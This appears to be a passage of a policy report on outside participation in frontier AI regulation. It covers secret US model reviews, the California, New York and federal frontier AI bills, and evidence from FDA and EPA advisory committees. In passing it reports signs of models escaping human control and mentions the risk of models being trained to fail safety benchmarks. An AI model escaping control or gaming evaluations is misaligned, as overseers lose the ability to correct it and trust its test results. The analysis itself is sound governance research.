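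AI is harder to divide this way because nobody knows exactly what a model can do until after training, whereas an engineer chooses the length of an encryption key. The nearest equivalent to key length is the amount of computing used in training, which developers know in advance. De Mooy warned that this figure is only a rough screen, because more efficient methods can produce a dangerous model below a given threshold and later fine-tuning can add abilities with little computing. Officials could still publish a computing threshold above which a developer should ask for a review, and keep the deciding test classified.

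Applied to the whole framework, and drawing partly on De Mooy's proposals, the division might look like this:

| Part of the review | Reason to keep some of it secret | What officials could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Developers could train to fail them, and attackers could learn from them | The kinds of ability that count |
| Threshold | A developer could stop just below it | A rough screen for seeking a review |
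| Results for a model | They may reveal trade secrets or unrepaired flaws | The number, length and outcomes of reviews |
| Trusted partners | Attackers might target organisations on the list | The criteria for choosing them |
| Deadlines and appeals | None apparent | The full rules |

Deadlines and appeals are the easiest part to publish, and the lack of public rules on them causes much of the unpredictability. The order doesn't specify what happens if officials haven't finished after 30 days. De Mooy proposed that the developer then be free to release the model unless the government invokes a defined legal power and gives its reasons.

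### Cleared assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists proposed a compromise in October 2026. The Defense Department would have federally funded research and development centres check the NSA's evaluation standards. These centres do research for the government under long-term agreements. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and suitable staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

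This would probably catch some technical errors without exposing the tests. But the centres are less independent of the government than of the companies. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which funds several of the centres, so they might hesitate to criticise the NSA's work. Their review would also take time, but they could check the method once, before any particular model arrived, so the review wouldn't use up each developer's 30 days.

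The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. By De Mooy's count, about 100 organisations had early access by August, although no criteria had been published. A small hospital network could use such criteria to argue that it qualifies. NIST could also give consumer groups and small firms a say in who gets access by publishing the criteria in draft for comment, as it does with its testing guidance. The research centres would not give them that say, because their staff would be experts rather than representatives of these groups.

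### Effects on quality that outsiders cannot judge

Outsiders can already judge part of the framework's coverage. The order's benchmarks measure only cyber abilities, so the framework could miss a model that helps someone make a biological weapon unless officials test for that separately. The exemption for open models is also a serious gap because their release can't be reversed.

They cannot tell whether the benchmarks measure the right things, and publishing the framework would not change that while the benchmarks remain classified. But it would show whether the review is practical, for instance whether a developer's engineers can repair a flaw while their access to the model is restricted. It would also show whether officials must update the threshold as models improve.

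It is also unknown how the companies' edits in July changed the framework. They may have corrected an unworkable security requirement or narrowed the definition of a covered model, and finding out would require both the July draft and the final text. Without both, neither critics nor the administration can show whether the private talks weakened or improved the framework.

Even if a model causes serious damage after release, the public may not learn whether the reviewers missed the danger, saw it and accepted it, or never examined the model because its developer had not volunteered it for review.

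## Participation in US frontier AI laws and bills

State legislatures and Congress are also writing rules for frontier models, and they have to publish the text before they vote. But a legislature can't amend a statute every time models improve, so it leaves many details to an agency or to the developers. Outsiders' influence over those details depends on the statute.

### California's Board of Frontier Models

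SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have given outsiders an unusually strong role. It would have created a Board of Frontier Models that, unlike an advisory committee, could block regulations. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train.

The final text gave the board nine seats:

| Who appoints | Seats |
|---|---|
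| Governor, with state Senate confirmation | One member from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure |
| Speaker of the Assembly | Two academics with expertise in AI |
| Senate Rules Committee | Two members of any background |

From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have issued yearly regulations updating the computing thresholds and setting requirements for audits of developers. The regulations would have needed the board's approval to take effect.

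The first version of the bill, in February 2024, created a Frontier Model Division inside the Department of Technology but no board. By the summer, the bill had added a five-member board to oversee the division, with one seat each for the open-source community, industry and academia and two for legislative appointees. In August, Wiener removed the division, gave its rule-writing to the agency and enlarged the board to nine, mostly by adding experts. Anthropic had asked for the division's removal in a public letter in July, and Wiener said the amendments addressed the company's core concerns, which makes the link between request and change unusually clear to outsiders.

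The bill reserved no seat for consumers, workers or civil rights groups, though the Senate committee could have chosen people from them. Members could not hold a financial interest in a company the board regulated, so the industry member would have had to come from a firm the bill did not cover. This would have reduced the risk of regulatory capture, but it would also have left the board without anyone currently working on the models it dealt with.

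Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people use them. The board never met, so evidence on committees with this much power must come from other fields, such as organ allocation.

### The working group and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom turned to a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, led the group. It published a draft report on 18 March 2025, took comments for three weeks and released the final version on 17 June.

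The final report kept the draft's main ideas: developers should disclose more about safety, outsiders should evaluate models, employees should be able to report dangers, and the state should collect incident reports. The clearest addition was new evidence. Drawing on developers' own reports, the final version noted that signs of models helping novices with weapons or escaping human control had grown since March. Commenters may have pointed the group to some of this material, but its members would probably have found it anyway, so the delay itself seems to have improved the report.

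SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, follows much of the group's advice. It requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own framework for testing models and deciding on their release, and it does not create a Board of Frontier Models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie report, describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the power to check their claims. Developers therefore write most of the evaluation standard, and the law gives nobody else a formal chance to comment before they adopt it.

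The same law creates a 14-member consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, with three members from labour organisations and three from groups such as consumer advocates. Legislators could have created a similar representative body for safety frameworks but evidently chose not to.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions of frontier developer and frontier model. The department must consider input from stakeholders, "including academics, industry, the open-source community, and governmental entities". The list isn't exhaustive, but it doesn't mention consumer or civil rights groups. The department does not have to publish a draft, and its recommendations take effect only if the legislature amends the law.

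According to the Carnegie report, implementation of SB 53 has barely begun. California still has to decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The report also urges the state to strengthen its pool of evaluators and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. These points don't establish whether SB 53 has made models safer.

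A state that relies on experts rather than representatives is recruiting from the same small group as AI companies. Cuéllar, who helped lead the working group and write the Carnegie report, now works for Anthropic. One of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI, and another of its writers has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The report discloses these moves and states that the work came first, so they are not evidence of bias.

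### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement with the legislature to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law is close to SB 53 and has no such bar on release. This change, the most important to the law, came from bargaining between the governor and legislators, and there is no file of public comments to show who persuaded them.

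The amended law, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, authorises a new office in the Department of Financial Services to adopt regulations "as needed" and to consider further reporting requirements. The law does not create an advisory committee or a comment procedure of its own, so the state's general rules on consultation apply.

Those rules could give small organisations a fair amount of time to comment. The department normally circulates a draft before it formally proposes a regulation, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Regulatory Activity Financial Services Law*. PYMNTS's *New York Seeks Public Comment on Proposed BNPL Regulations* reported that in February 2026 the department allowed about ten days for comments on a draft rule for "buy now, pay later" lenders and would allow another 60 after the formal proposal. Ten days is very short for a group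 that isn't already watching the department's website, but 60 is more than twice the longest comment period for the EU Code.

So far the office seems to be working mainly through guidance. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the registration portal is open and that, under the guidance, large developers must submit their summaries of risks from internal use within 30 days after each quarter. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In September Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help review the companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, so some expertise will come from outside both the industry and the department.

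Anyone commenting on a future New York rule will have less evidence than the developers, who will know about their own incidents. The law exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from public records requests, and the office's first annual report, with anonymised totals and any recommended changes to the Act, isn't due until January 2028.

### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, is the most detailed of the four on how an agency would make rules. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and require every regulation under the Act to follow the ordinary notice-and-comment procedure in section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act. Commenters would have legal rights that they lack when NIST consults on voluntary guidance.

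The bill sorts developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations into three tiers, measuring revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months:

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model; report safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit |
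| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed independent verifier |

Rep. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the spending test would spare smaller innovators from red tape. It does, but a developer must pass both tests to leave the lowest tier, so a laboratory that had spent $3 billion and earned almost nothing would stay there however dangerous its model was.

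Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days of enactment. One would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Another would govern the licensing of verifiers, including their independence from the AI industry. The last would define which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger new duties.

The Under Secretary could also raise the computing and financial thresholds by regulation, but could not lower them. A developer that thinks it should be exempt could therefore benefit from commenting, but a civil society group worried about efficient models that are dangerous below 10^26 operations would not, because only Congress could lower the threshold. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for the decision.

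Verifiers would have a lot of influence over the tests. Each licence applicant would submit a plan listing the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were adequate. The public could comment on the general rule for licences, but the rulemaking section doesn't require the Under Secretary to publish individual plans or take comments on them. The Under Secretary could therefore approve a weak biology test that no outside biologist had seen.

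The bill's licensing rule must include procedures for forming expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, to advise on granting and revoking licences. The bill does not set the panels' size, membership or how often they meet. If the panels gave collective advice, the Federal Advisory Committee Act would probably apply and require a fair balance of viewpoints. But the members would be experts judging applicants one at a time. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* covers the whole bill and mentions no representative committee, so small firms, workers and consumers would depend on written comments.

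### From the June draft to the November rewrite

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Reps. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. They sought feedback before introducing a bill, according to *US Federal*, by Samp, Tobey and colleagues. The FRONTIER Act followed on 23 July.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft included independent verification organisations, transparency duties, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. The July bill kept the verification organisations and reserved them for the top tier, with ordinary annual audits for the tier below. The sponsors' summary describes the bill's rulemaking power as "narrow" and lists no whistleblower protections.

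Most of the public argument concerned preemption, the power of a federal law to override state ones. The June draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the clause in court against state measures (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption made it harmful on balance (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, told the Washington Examiner that the draft would trade away laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

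The July bill narrowed the clause to new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. It expressly preserved laws protecting minors and laws of general application, which addresses part of Haworth's complaint. But the sponsors' summary does not include the three-year limit, and it lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets, so the new version may have been worse for those three states.

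Rep. Scott Peters credited "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving the bill. This is good evidence that the sponsors listened, but he did not link any clause to a specific comment, and the sponsors do not appear to have published the submissions. Of the changes, the narrower preemption clause best matches the public objections. There is no similar match for the tiers, the rulemaking power or the verifiers. At least one drafting error also remained after the feedback. A copy of the bill dated the day before its introduction cites definitions by letter, although they are numbered.

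The bill changed again after the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November Trahan published an outline under which federal law would override only state laws that are less protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The critics had argued for something close to this in June but got much less in the July bill, so the election probably contributed more to the change than their comments did.

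LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to two House committees and no further action. By the end of November, Trahan had not released the full text of her rewrite. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who has not endorsed the changes. The current Congress ends in early January, and a bill that hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced.

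### Is 180 days enough?

The deadline covers everything from setting up the office to issuing the final rules. An invented but fairly generous timetable might look like this:

| Step | Days |
|---|---|
| Appoint the Under Secretary, hire staff and draft three rules | 60 |
| White House review of the drafts | 20 |
| Public comment | 45 |
| Read the comments, revise the rules and write the answers | 45 |
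| Final clearance | 10 |

The White House can take up to 90 days to review a significant rule, and it normally does so both before the rule is proposed and before it is made final. Two 90-day reviews would use all 180 days, so officials would have to speed them up or miss the deadline.

A 45-day comment period has about 32 working days. If one policy specialist needs ten working days to read a proposal, consult technical advisers and write a useful comment, three rules would take her 30, leaving almost no time for other work. A large developer can give each rule to a different team. The rules also depend on each other, because commenters need to know which changes to a model will trigger the framework requirements before they can judge those requirements properly.

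A small organisation could therefore realistically respond to one of the rules, but probably not to all three. It would do well to choose the licensing rule, which determines who may judge the largest developers and how independent they must be. The Under Secretary must review the framework rule every year, and any amendment would give the organisation another chance to comment through notice and comment. The bill requires no yearly review of the licensing rule.

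Congress could ease the problem, with little delay to developers' duties, by moving the deadline for the framework rule from day 180 to day 240. Large developers would not have to publish their frameworks until a year after enactment, so they would still have four months to comply. The three comment periods would no longer have to coincide. But a longer deadline would help small groups only if the office used the extra days for public comment, and the bill, like section 553, sets no minimum comment period.

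## Drug advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States, has consulted outside committees for more than fifty years and publishes transcripts of their meetings. The public usually also learns if a drug proves dangerous after approval, so researchers can compare the committees' advice with what happened later, which nobody can yet do for AI.

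### How a committee meeting works

When FDA staff want outside advice on a drug, they convene a standing committee for the relevant field, such as cancer or arthritis. Most members are physicians, researchers or statisticians with terms of up to four years, and the agency can add temporary members who know the disease. According to the FDA, the committees also include a consumer representative, an industry representative and sometimes a patient representative.

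Consumer and patient representatives normally vote on drug committees. The industry representative can question speakers and join the discussion but cannot vote. This representative speaks for the whole regulated industry, not for any one company. Consumer organisations can help choose the consumer representatives, as Akin's *FDA Seeks To Recruit Scientific Expertise And Consumer Voices To Advisory Committees* (2026) explains.

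Before the meeting, FDA staff and the company each write a briefing paper on the trial results. The agency normally publishes the papers at least two business days ahead, so outsiders may have only two days to read hundreds of pages. At the meeting, the company and the FDA's reviewers present their views and answer committee members' questions.

Anyone may ask to speak at the public hearing, which lasts about an hour. The FDA encourages speakers to disclose payments from the drug's maker but does not require it. At a hearing on flibanserin, a drug for low sexual desire in women, many speakers who supported approval had received money from its maker or belonged to a coalition campaigning for such drugs, according to *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy* in the Yale Journal on Regulation.

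Members then vote on questions that FDA staff have written, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a certain group of patients. They vote at the same time, usually electronically, and explain their votes afterwards. The FDA makes the final decision and can disagree with the committee's vote.

### Approving a drug and releasing a model

A committee on frontier models could borrow much of this procedure, but it would be judging a very different kind of product:

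| | New drug | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides in the US | The FDA, before any sale | Normally the developer |
| Purpose | A stated use in stated patients | Almost any task |
| Main evidence | Trials in people with the disease | Tests of abilities and safeguards, often without real users |
| Changes after release | The substance stays the same | The developer or users can modify the model |
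| Who bears the risk | Mostly the patients who take it | Also people who never use it |
| Time for review | Usually eight to twelve months | Often weeks |
| Reversal | The company can stop selling it | Impossible once the weights are public |

A drug committee can vote yes or no because it considers one substance for one use. Nobody could weigh all the benefits and harms of a general-purpose model this way. A committee on AI could still answer narrower questions, such as whether a developer's tests support its claim that a model gives novices no real help in making weapons.

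Independent experts are also easier to find for drugs than for frontier AI models. A university cardiologist can judge a trial of a heart drug without having worked for the manufacturer, because trial methods are public and similar across companies. Experts on frontier models often work for the developers, and a committee couldn't examine secret test questions in a public meeting.

### How often the agency follows the vote

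Two studies have measured agreement between the committees and the FDA. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) covered drugs and medical devices. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covered only prescription drugs and checked the FDA's decisions at two dates.

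| | Zhang and colleagues | Daval and colleagues, one year after the vote | Daval and colleagues, by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of meetings | 2008–2015 | 2010–2021 | 2010–2021 |
| Votes | 376, of all kinds | 215, on new drugs | 207, on new drugs |
| Positive votes followed | 77% | 85% | 97% |
| Negative votes followed | 81% | 88% | 67% |
| All votes followed | 78% | 86% | 88% |

The separate rates for Zhang and colleagues come from MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019), which reported the shares of recommendations that the agency did not follow. Daval and colleagues also counted votes on new uses, safety measures and withdrawals, and found 88% agreement across the 298 votes they could classify.

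The studies seem to disagree about which side is more cautious. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was stricter than its advisers in about three-quarters of disagreements, while Daval and colleagues found that the agency more often approved a drug after a negative vote than refused one after a positive vote. Most of the difference comes from how long the researchers tracked the FDA's decisions. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the agency was stricter than the committee on 48 new products in Zhang and colleagues' study, but that 29 of them were later approved.

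A longer follow-up period also makes the FDA look more willing to overrule negative advice than it was. In the later study, the median time from a negative vote to approval was 700 days, compared with 74 days after a positive one, and new trial results may have come out in between. For example, a committee advised the FDA to defer its decision on a new use of the cancer drug pembrolizumab, and the FDA approved that use only after the trial results were available. But the FDA approved another cancer drug, selinexor, without waiting for the trial results its advisers had asked to see.

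Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more likely to depart from a committee's advice when members were divided. It was also much less likely to follow votes on safety measures, such as new warnings. It departed from 13 of 27 such votes, and in 12 of them it did not act within a year. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA agreed with 23 of 26 safety votes, though both samples are small and the later one excludes devices.

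### Why agreement does not prove that the advice helped

Daval and colleagues offered several explanations for why the agency and its advisers agree so often. The advisers may persuade the agency, they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or the agency may organise a committee in a way that favours the answer it wants. Only the first explanation would mean the advice influenced the agency.

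*Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs* (Lavertu and Weimer, 2011) provides some better evidence of influence. It uses approvals from 1997 to 2006 to estimate the effect of the committee's voting margin. A larger share of votes in favour made a drug more likely to be approved and shortened the wait for approved drugs and devices. Strong trial data could still explain part of this, because the same data would impress both the committee and the FDA.

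An agency that follows its committee's advice can also repeat the committee's mistakes. The FDA's arthritis committee twice recommended Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 after researchers linked it to heart problems. *Does Advisory Committee Transparency Lead to Better Regulatory Decision Making?* (Gaffney, 2013) reports that the drug may have caused as many as 139,000 additional heart attacks. A study of how often the FDA agrees with its committees would count Vioxx as a success, since the agency approved the drug as the committee recommended.

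*Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) estimates how often the committees are right, using a mathematical model of how members learn from presenters' answers, fitted to transcripts and votes from 2007 to 2020. The expected chance of a correct recommendation was above 80% for seven of 15 committees and below 50% for four. The low figures came almost entirely from members' preferences, such as a strong reluctance to approve a bad drug, rather than from poor information.

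The researchers also estimated that cutting the time for discussion would generally make recommendations much less accurate, and that changing the membership would have mixed effects. These results depend on the model's assumptions, because the researchers inferred from the discussion whether a product was good and did not check its later safety record.

### Financial ties to one company or to several

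Members of drug advisory committees often do paid work for drug companies, and researchers have studied whether this affects their votes. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial interest only in the sponsor, the company seeking approval, had odds of voting in its favour 1.49 times as high as members without ties. For members who sat on an advisory board only for the sponsor, the odds were 4.97 times as high.

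If 60% of members without ties voted for a drug, these odds would mean that about 69% of those with ties only to the sponsor did so, and 88% of those only on the sponsor's advisory board. The votes of members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors did not differ detectably from those of members with no ties.

Payment may not be the whole explanation, because a company is likely to recruit doctors who already favor its drug. Later evidence is also less clear. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* reports a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but the opposite under a broader one. Zhang and colleagues found no association between members' conflicts and whether the agency disagreed with the committee.

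If Pham-Kanter's pattern holds for AI, an adviser who consults for only one developer would be a greater concern than one who consults for several when a committee is judging a particular model. The pattern might not hold when the committee is setting a general testing standard. Rival drug companies want different outcomes for a given drug, but all AI developers may want a cheaper test, and an adviser paid by five of them would have no financial reason to oppose it.

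Patient and consumer representatives can also have ties to drug companies. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) studied 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of the meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group with drug company funding. At 11%, the sponsor itself funded the group. The committees often did not disclose these ties, and the FDA's form for members has no explicit question about them. The study did not test whether these representatives voted differently.

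### When members vote one after another

Until 2007, committee members voted aloud in turn. Those who voted late could hear which side was winning and might follow the majority against their own judgment, which economists call herding. The FDA switched to simultaneous votes to prevent this, which also let researchers compare votes before and after the change.

Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, estimated that around half of committee members would vote against their own assessment if earlier votes went the other way. Only about 9% of the sequential votes actually involved herding, because earlier votes often agreed with the member's own view. Temporary members were more likely to herd than regular ones.

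By contrast, *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* found that in a heart device panel's meetings from 1997 to 2005, members who voted later were more likely to be in the minority. But the researchers included only meetings where somebody dissented, which excluded any where everyone followed the first voters.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, the most useful study of the switch to simultaneous voting, compared 563 meetings on drugs and devices between 1999 and 2016 and also examined what happened to the drugs. Unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26% after the switch. Members also raised a wider range of topics, asked each other more questions and shared the speaking time more equally. The researchers argue that members who could no longer learn from earlier votes had more reason to find out what their colleagues knew before voting, and that this explains most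 of the fall in unanimity.

Among drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved, the share that later left the market for safety or effectiveness reasons fell from 8.6% (six of 70) to 3.4% (five of 145). Among drugs approved without a boxed warning, the most prominent safety warning on a drug's label, the share that later received one fell from 33% to 9%. The committees recommended about the same share of drugs as before, so they had not simply become more cautious.

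The fall in boxed warnings remained significant after the researchers adjusted for newer drugs' shorter time on sale. Too few drugs were withdrawn to tell whether withdrawals also fell. Congress strengthened drug safety law in 2007, and conflict-of-interest rules became stricter around then, so the new voting method may not explain all of the improvement. Still, this is fairly good evidence that the new method improved the advice, and an AI committee could adopt it at almost no cost.

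### Hard cases go to committees

It is much harder to tell whether consulting a committee helps, because the FDA chooses which drugs to refer and says it seeks advice on close calls. Since 2007, the law has required the agency either to refer a drug with a new active ingredient to a committee or to explain why not, which still leaves it a lot of choice.

Comparing drugs that went to a committee with drugs that did not can mislead. Suppose that 2% of easy cases later cause serious harm, and that 15% of hard cases would do so without outside advice. The agency sends only the hard cases to a committee, whose advice cuts their rate to 10%. The drugs that went to a committee would still have five times the rate of serious harm, although the advice had prevented a third of the harm in that group.

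Susan Moffitt, a political scientist, found signs of this selection among 565 drugs that the FDA approved between 1986 and 2009. According to Gaffney, drugs with priority status, which the agency gives to major advances, were 3.75 times more likely to go to a committee. The FDA also consulted committees less after it became subject to review deadlines. A fast release schedule could likewise lead an AI agency to skip outside advice on the models that most need it.

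Moffitt then tried to adjust for the drugs' underlying risks. Drugs that had gone to a committee were 2.5 times more likely to carry a boxed warning after review, which may mean the discussion brought risks to light early. Drugs reviewed by committees without conflict-of-interest waivers had significantly fewer safety alerts later. Both findings suggest good advice improves safety, but the statistics can't fully account for doubts FDA staff had about a drug but never recorded as data.

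Her sample also included only approved drugs, so if a committee persuaded the FDA to reject a dangerous drug, the results would not show that benefit. An agency could get a clearer answer by sending a random share of its borderline cases to a committee and comparing them with the rest.

### Aducanumab

The best-known disagreement between the FDA and its advisers concerns aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that Biogen sold as Aduhelm. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because an early analysis predicted they would fail. The company later analysed more data and reported that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial showed no benefit.

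The neurology committee met on 6 November 2020. The FDA and Biogen had written a joint briefing document, in which the agency's clinical reviewers took a favourable view and its statistical reviewer disagreed. Eight members voted that the successful trial did not on its own provide strong evidence that the drug worked, one voted that it did, and two were uncertain. Ten voted that the trial could not serve as the primary evidence in light of everything else, none voted that it could, and one was uncertain.

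The FDA approved the drug anyway on 7 June 2021, on different grounds. Aducanumab clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The agency judged that this was reasonably likely to help patients and granted accelerated approval, which required Biogen to run another trial to confirm the benefit. The FDA did not reconvene the committee, which had not voted on that argument. Three members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues.

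The committee's advice still had influence outside the agency. Some hospitals refused to give aducanumab, and in April 2022 Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. Before the drug reached the committee, Joseph Ross, one of the researchers in the 2019 study, had told MedCity News that if the advisers found the evidence too weak, insurers might too. A published vote on an AI model could influence its customers and insurers in the same way, even if no agency had the power to stop the release.

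Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial, so nobody now expects to learn whether the drug helped patients. The withdrawal does not prove the committee right, because Biogen said it was changing its priorities and had no new concerns about safety or effectiveness. Two other drugs that clear amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slowed decline in large trials and won unanimous committee votes. These results give some support to the FDA's theory about amyloid, but the committee's judgment that aducanumab's own trials were unconvincing still looks sound.

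### Fewer meetings, then a partial return

The FDA had begun consulting its committees less often before this dispute. It held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021, according to Daval and colleagues. RAPS's *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval* reports that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021. Preparing for a meeting takes a lot of work, and the agency may have been relying more on its own reviewers.

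In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said that the agency "would like to get away" from panels on individual drugs. He considered them redundant and wanted to spend the time on broader questions, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. BioSpace's *FDA Flip-Flops on Scrapping Adcomms* reported that he soon denied saying the FDA would abandon the panels. Robert Califf, FDA commissioner under President Biden, had also wanted more discussion of topics that affect several products.

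The FDA went against three of seven committee votes in 2025, compared with 16% of votes between 2020 and 2024, according to analysts cited in *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (McKenzie, 2026). Two of the three decisions were approvals after negative votes, and the third was a rejection after a positive vote. Seven votes are too few to establish a trend. An insider told BioSpace that a hiring freeze had kept the FDA from recruiting temporary specialists for a cancer drug meeting in May 2025.

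Some outside advice moved to newer "expert panels", which the FDA convened without using its standing committees. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said that a decision to remove boxed warnings from menopause hormone treatments was "based on" one of these panels. Daval and Kesselheim questioned whether the panels comply with the Federal Advisory Committee Act, according to RAPS's *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate*. (The vaccine advisers whom the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed in 2025 belonged to a committee at a different agency.)

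Meetings on individual drugs resumed on 30 April 2026 after a nine-month gap, starting with two cancer drugs from AstraZeneca. In June a committee unanimously backed a Moderna flu vaccine that the FDA had earlier declined to review (Alvarado, 2026, *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*).

Outside advisers were sometimes less cautious than the agency's staff. In July a panel supported Replimune's melanoma drug, which the FDA had rejected twice, despite continuing concerns from the agency's scientists (Gardner, 2026, *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*). That month another panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides, short chains of amino acids, although there was little good evidence of their benefits or safety (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*). Kennedy's health movement had wanted that result.

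On 30 September the FDA (2026) began a national search for scientific experts and consumer representatives to fill current and expected vacancies. Applicants may nominate themselves, and the deadlines for first consideration passed in November. The announcement did not commit the agency to more meetings or to sending any particular kind of drug to a committee.

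## Replacing the members: US environmental and vaccine advisers

The FDA sometimes overrules its drug advisers but usually keeps them on. Since 2017, officials at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) have replaced their advisers, in several cases dismissing a whole committee at once. These advisers were mostly experts rather than stakeholder representatives, but the officials they advised also chose them.

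### Two committees at the EPA

In 1978 Congress told the EPA to set up a Science Advisory Board to advise on the science behind its rules. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, which Congress created in 1977, has seven members and the narrower job of reviewing the national limits on common air pollutants. The EPA administrator appoints the members of both and makes the final decisions.

The clean air committee has a legal advantage over most advisory committees. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to explain any important difference between a limit it proposes and the committee's advice. Courts also give the advice a lot of weight. In Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026), a lawyer recalled having called consistency with the advice both necessary and sufficient for a standard to survive in court. An administrator who wants a particular limit therefore has good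 reason to care who sits on the committee.

### The ban on grant-holders

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, President Trump's first EPA administrator, barred anyone who held an EPA grant from the agency's advisory committees. University scientists with EPA grants had to give up either the grant or the seat. Pruitt argued that advisers who relied on the agency's money could not be independent of it, and said members had received about $77 million in grants over three years. The ban exempted state, tribal and local governments, and it did not apply to people paid by companies the EPA regulates.

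GAO reviewed the EPA's appointments in 2019. For 20 people appointed to the two committees in fiscal year 2018, the files lacked the staff's written reasons for considering them the best qualified candidates. Ethics officials had also failed to sign and date 17 of the 74 financial disclosure forms that GAO checked.

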